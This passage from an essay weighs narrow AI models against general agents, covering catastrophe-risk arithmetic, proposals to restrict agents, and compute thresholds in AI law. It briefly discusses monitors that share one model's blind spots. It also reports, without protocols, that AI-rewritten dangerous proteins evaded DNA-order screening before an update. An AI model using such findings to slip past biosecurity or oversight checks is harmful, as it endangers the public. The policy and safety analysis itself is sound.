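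One general-purpose model could fill every role in this design, though narrow models might still be useful as independent checks. If the planner, the critic and the monitor are copies of one model, they may all miss the same flaw.

### A million safe models and one dangerous agent

Even if nearly all advanced AI arrived as bounded services, the risk of catastrophe could come almost entirely from the exceptions. If system *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of causing a catastrophe this year, and the systems are independent, the total risk is

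P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

Suppose one general agent has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and each of a million fraud-detection models has none. The total chance of a catastrophe from these systems is 1% with or without the fraud models. Including them lowers the average risk per system to about one in 100 million without making anyone safer. If each fraud model instead had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would rise to about 1.1%.

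Narrow models reduce total risk only if they replace agents or help control them. If five agents each carry an independent 1% risk, the total risk is 4.9%. If good narrow tools led companies to build only two, the total would fall to 2.0%. Useful evidence would therefore be a case where a company seriously considered a general agent but chose a narrow model. Payment scoring and ad ranking are poor examples because an autonomous agent was never a realistic alternative for those tasks.

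So far, companies have mostly added agents to their narrow models, as YouTube did with its recommender. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, separates tools for constrained settings from general-purpose ones, such as those that control a web browser or run any code. General-purpose tools that let an agent act directly greatly expand what it can do and increase the risks.

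### What a restriction on agents would cost

The persistence of narrow models supports a more modest argument about policy. If these models already provide much of AI's value, society would lose less by restricting general agents.

Aguirre (2025) argues in *How to not build AGI* that artificial general intelligence is not inevitable, and he proposes ways to prevent it. In *Engineering the future*, a companion chapter of Keep The Future Human, he describes the alternative, which he calls Tool AI. He assesses systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks systems with only one of these properties, such as the Go program AlphaGo, are the least problematic. He says systems with two require major efforts to manage, and that nobody should build systems with all three until developers can guarantee their safety.

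Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little", since researchers with powerful tools could still make most of the discoveries they want, though more slowly. He accepts that slower progress on cures is a real drawback. His proposals in Keep The Future Human include tracking the use of computing power, capping it for AI systems, and holding developers strictly liable for highly autonomous, general and capable systems. The Foresight Institute has developed a similar scenario, with powerful but controllable systems that have limited agency.

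*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system in which a trained predictor answers questions without regard to the consequences of its answers, while ordinary code, which people can audit, decides when to search a database or run a program. This would keep some of the benefits of agency, but the paper leaves the design of full agents, where competition would test the idea hardest, to later work.

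Critics doubt that AI tools would stay distinct from agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and that companies want agents because their users do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly predicts that selection will favor systems that pursue an outcome, such as happier customers, over systems that carry out a single instruction.

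*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises a different problem. It accepts that language models used as tools are largely harmless, but it expects researchers to build agents anyway, and good planning tools would make those agents more powerful when they arrive. It therefore considers the opposite policy, slowing down planning tools and speeding up agents. The worry about planning tools hardly applies to a fraud model, which can't plan.

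Narrow models are only a partial answer to critics of a ban on general agents. Fraud detection, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction would survive a ban. But a ban would rule out whatever general agents would add to these, and narrow models can't supply most of it. A ban might also make narrow models more expensive, because companies would lose the coding agents that help build and maintain them.

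Some narrow systems also operate within fixed limits, as DeepMind's cooling controller does. Engineers can similarly restrict a general agent by limiting its tools, budget and time. These limits are less effective when the agent can run any code, because no simple program can reliably tell harmful code from useful code.

### Harms that narrow models can cause

Narrow models carry risks of their own. Drexler warned in a 2019 report that AI services could empower bad actors and could harm people while pleasing them, for example through addictive games.

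Biological design is probably the most serious case. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used the Evo models, which are pretrained on DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of about 300 designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses don't infect people, and Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the original training data. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used protein design models to rewrite dangerous proteins on the computer. The software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many of the rewritten versions. After an update, it caught about 97% of those most likely to still work.

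Someone with bad intentions would still need a laboratory and a lot of skill. General-purpose models could reduce the skill needed, since language model agents have already chosen and combined protein models to design antibody fragments. The risks from narrow and general models therefore aren't independent, and the simple formula above can understate the danger of having both.

The evidence on whether recommenders change political opinions is mixed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the apps, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025),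 Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Changing how many hostile partisan posts users saw moved their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

Two points is a small effect, but ranking models reach billions of people for years, and neither experiment measured effects at that scale or over that length of time. Aguirre expects feeds to move on to addictive content that AI generates for each person. If he is right, a general-purpose model would generate the content and a narrow model might choose what to show.

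In finance, fast automated systems can fail before anyone intervenes. In 2012, a programming error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused its software to send unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, by Khandani and Lo, describes a failure that spread across funds. Funds with similar statistical strategies lost heavily within days, probably because one or more of them sold quickly and moved prices against the rest. Neither case involved modern machine learning, but similar failures could happen with it.

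Consolidation onto shared models could make correlated failures more likely. Suppose ten lenders each use their own credit model, and each model has an independent 1% chance of a serious error in a given year. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in 10²⁰. If the lenders share one such model, that chance is 1%, although the expected number of failures is the same. If the shared model underestimated default rates, as TabPFN-3 did in the credit risk comparison, all ten lenders could set aside too little money at the same time.

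### Size and generality in law

Laws on advanced AI often use training computation to decide which models to cover, and many add a test of generality. The generality test matters because training computation alone can't distinguish a very large narrow model, such as Meta's ad model GEM, from a general one.

Meta mentions several thousand graphics processors but does not give a total for GEM's training computation. If 4,000 chips each performed 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training would pass 10²³ operations in about nine hours, 10²⁵ in about five weeks and 10²⁶ in about a year. GEM may therefore be well above the lower thresholds.

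| Rule | Computation | Test of generality | Would it cover GEM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ (guideline) | Yes | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ | Yes, the model must be general-purpose | Probably not |
| California's 2025 law on frontier models | More than 10²⁶ | Yes | Probably not |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Not in its interim threshold | Only above 10²⁶ |

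GEM fails the European Commission's test of generality because it outputs predictions about ads, not language or images. It learns from many advertising objectives, but these are hardly a wide range of distinct tasks. California's law also seems to exclude GEM, since it covers models "designed for generality of output". GEM's status could change if Meta extended it to write the ads as well.

A threshold based only on size could cover an ad ranker that has little in common with a general agent. Aguirre's cap on computing power might have this problem. His liability rule would avoid it because it applies only to systems that are also autonomous and general.

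Tests of generality have the opposite weakness. Evo 2, one of the models behind the virus designs, has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. At roughly six operations per parameter per letter, training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU's guidelines don't presume Evo 2 to be general-purpose, because it generates DNA. The revoked American order would have covered it through its lower threshold for biology, but California's threshold is about 50 times higher than the compute used to train Evo 2.

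Rules about how models are used can fill part of this gap. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems, whatever the size of the models. The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts fraud detection. Such rules suit narrow models because a regulator can say in advance what each one is for. They are harder to apply to a general agent, whose users may find purposes nobody listed.
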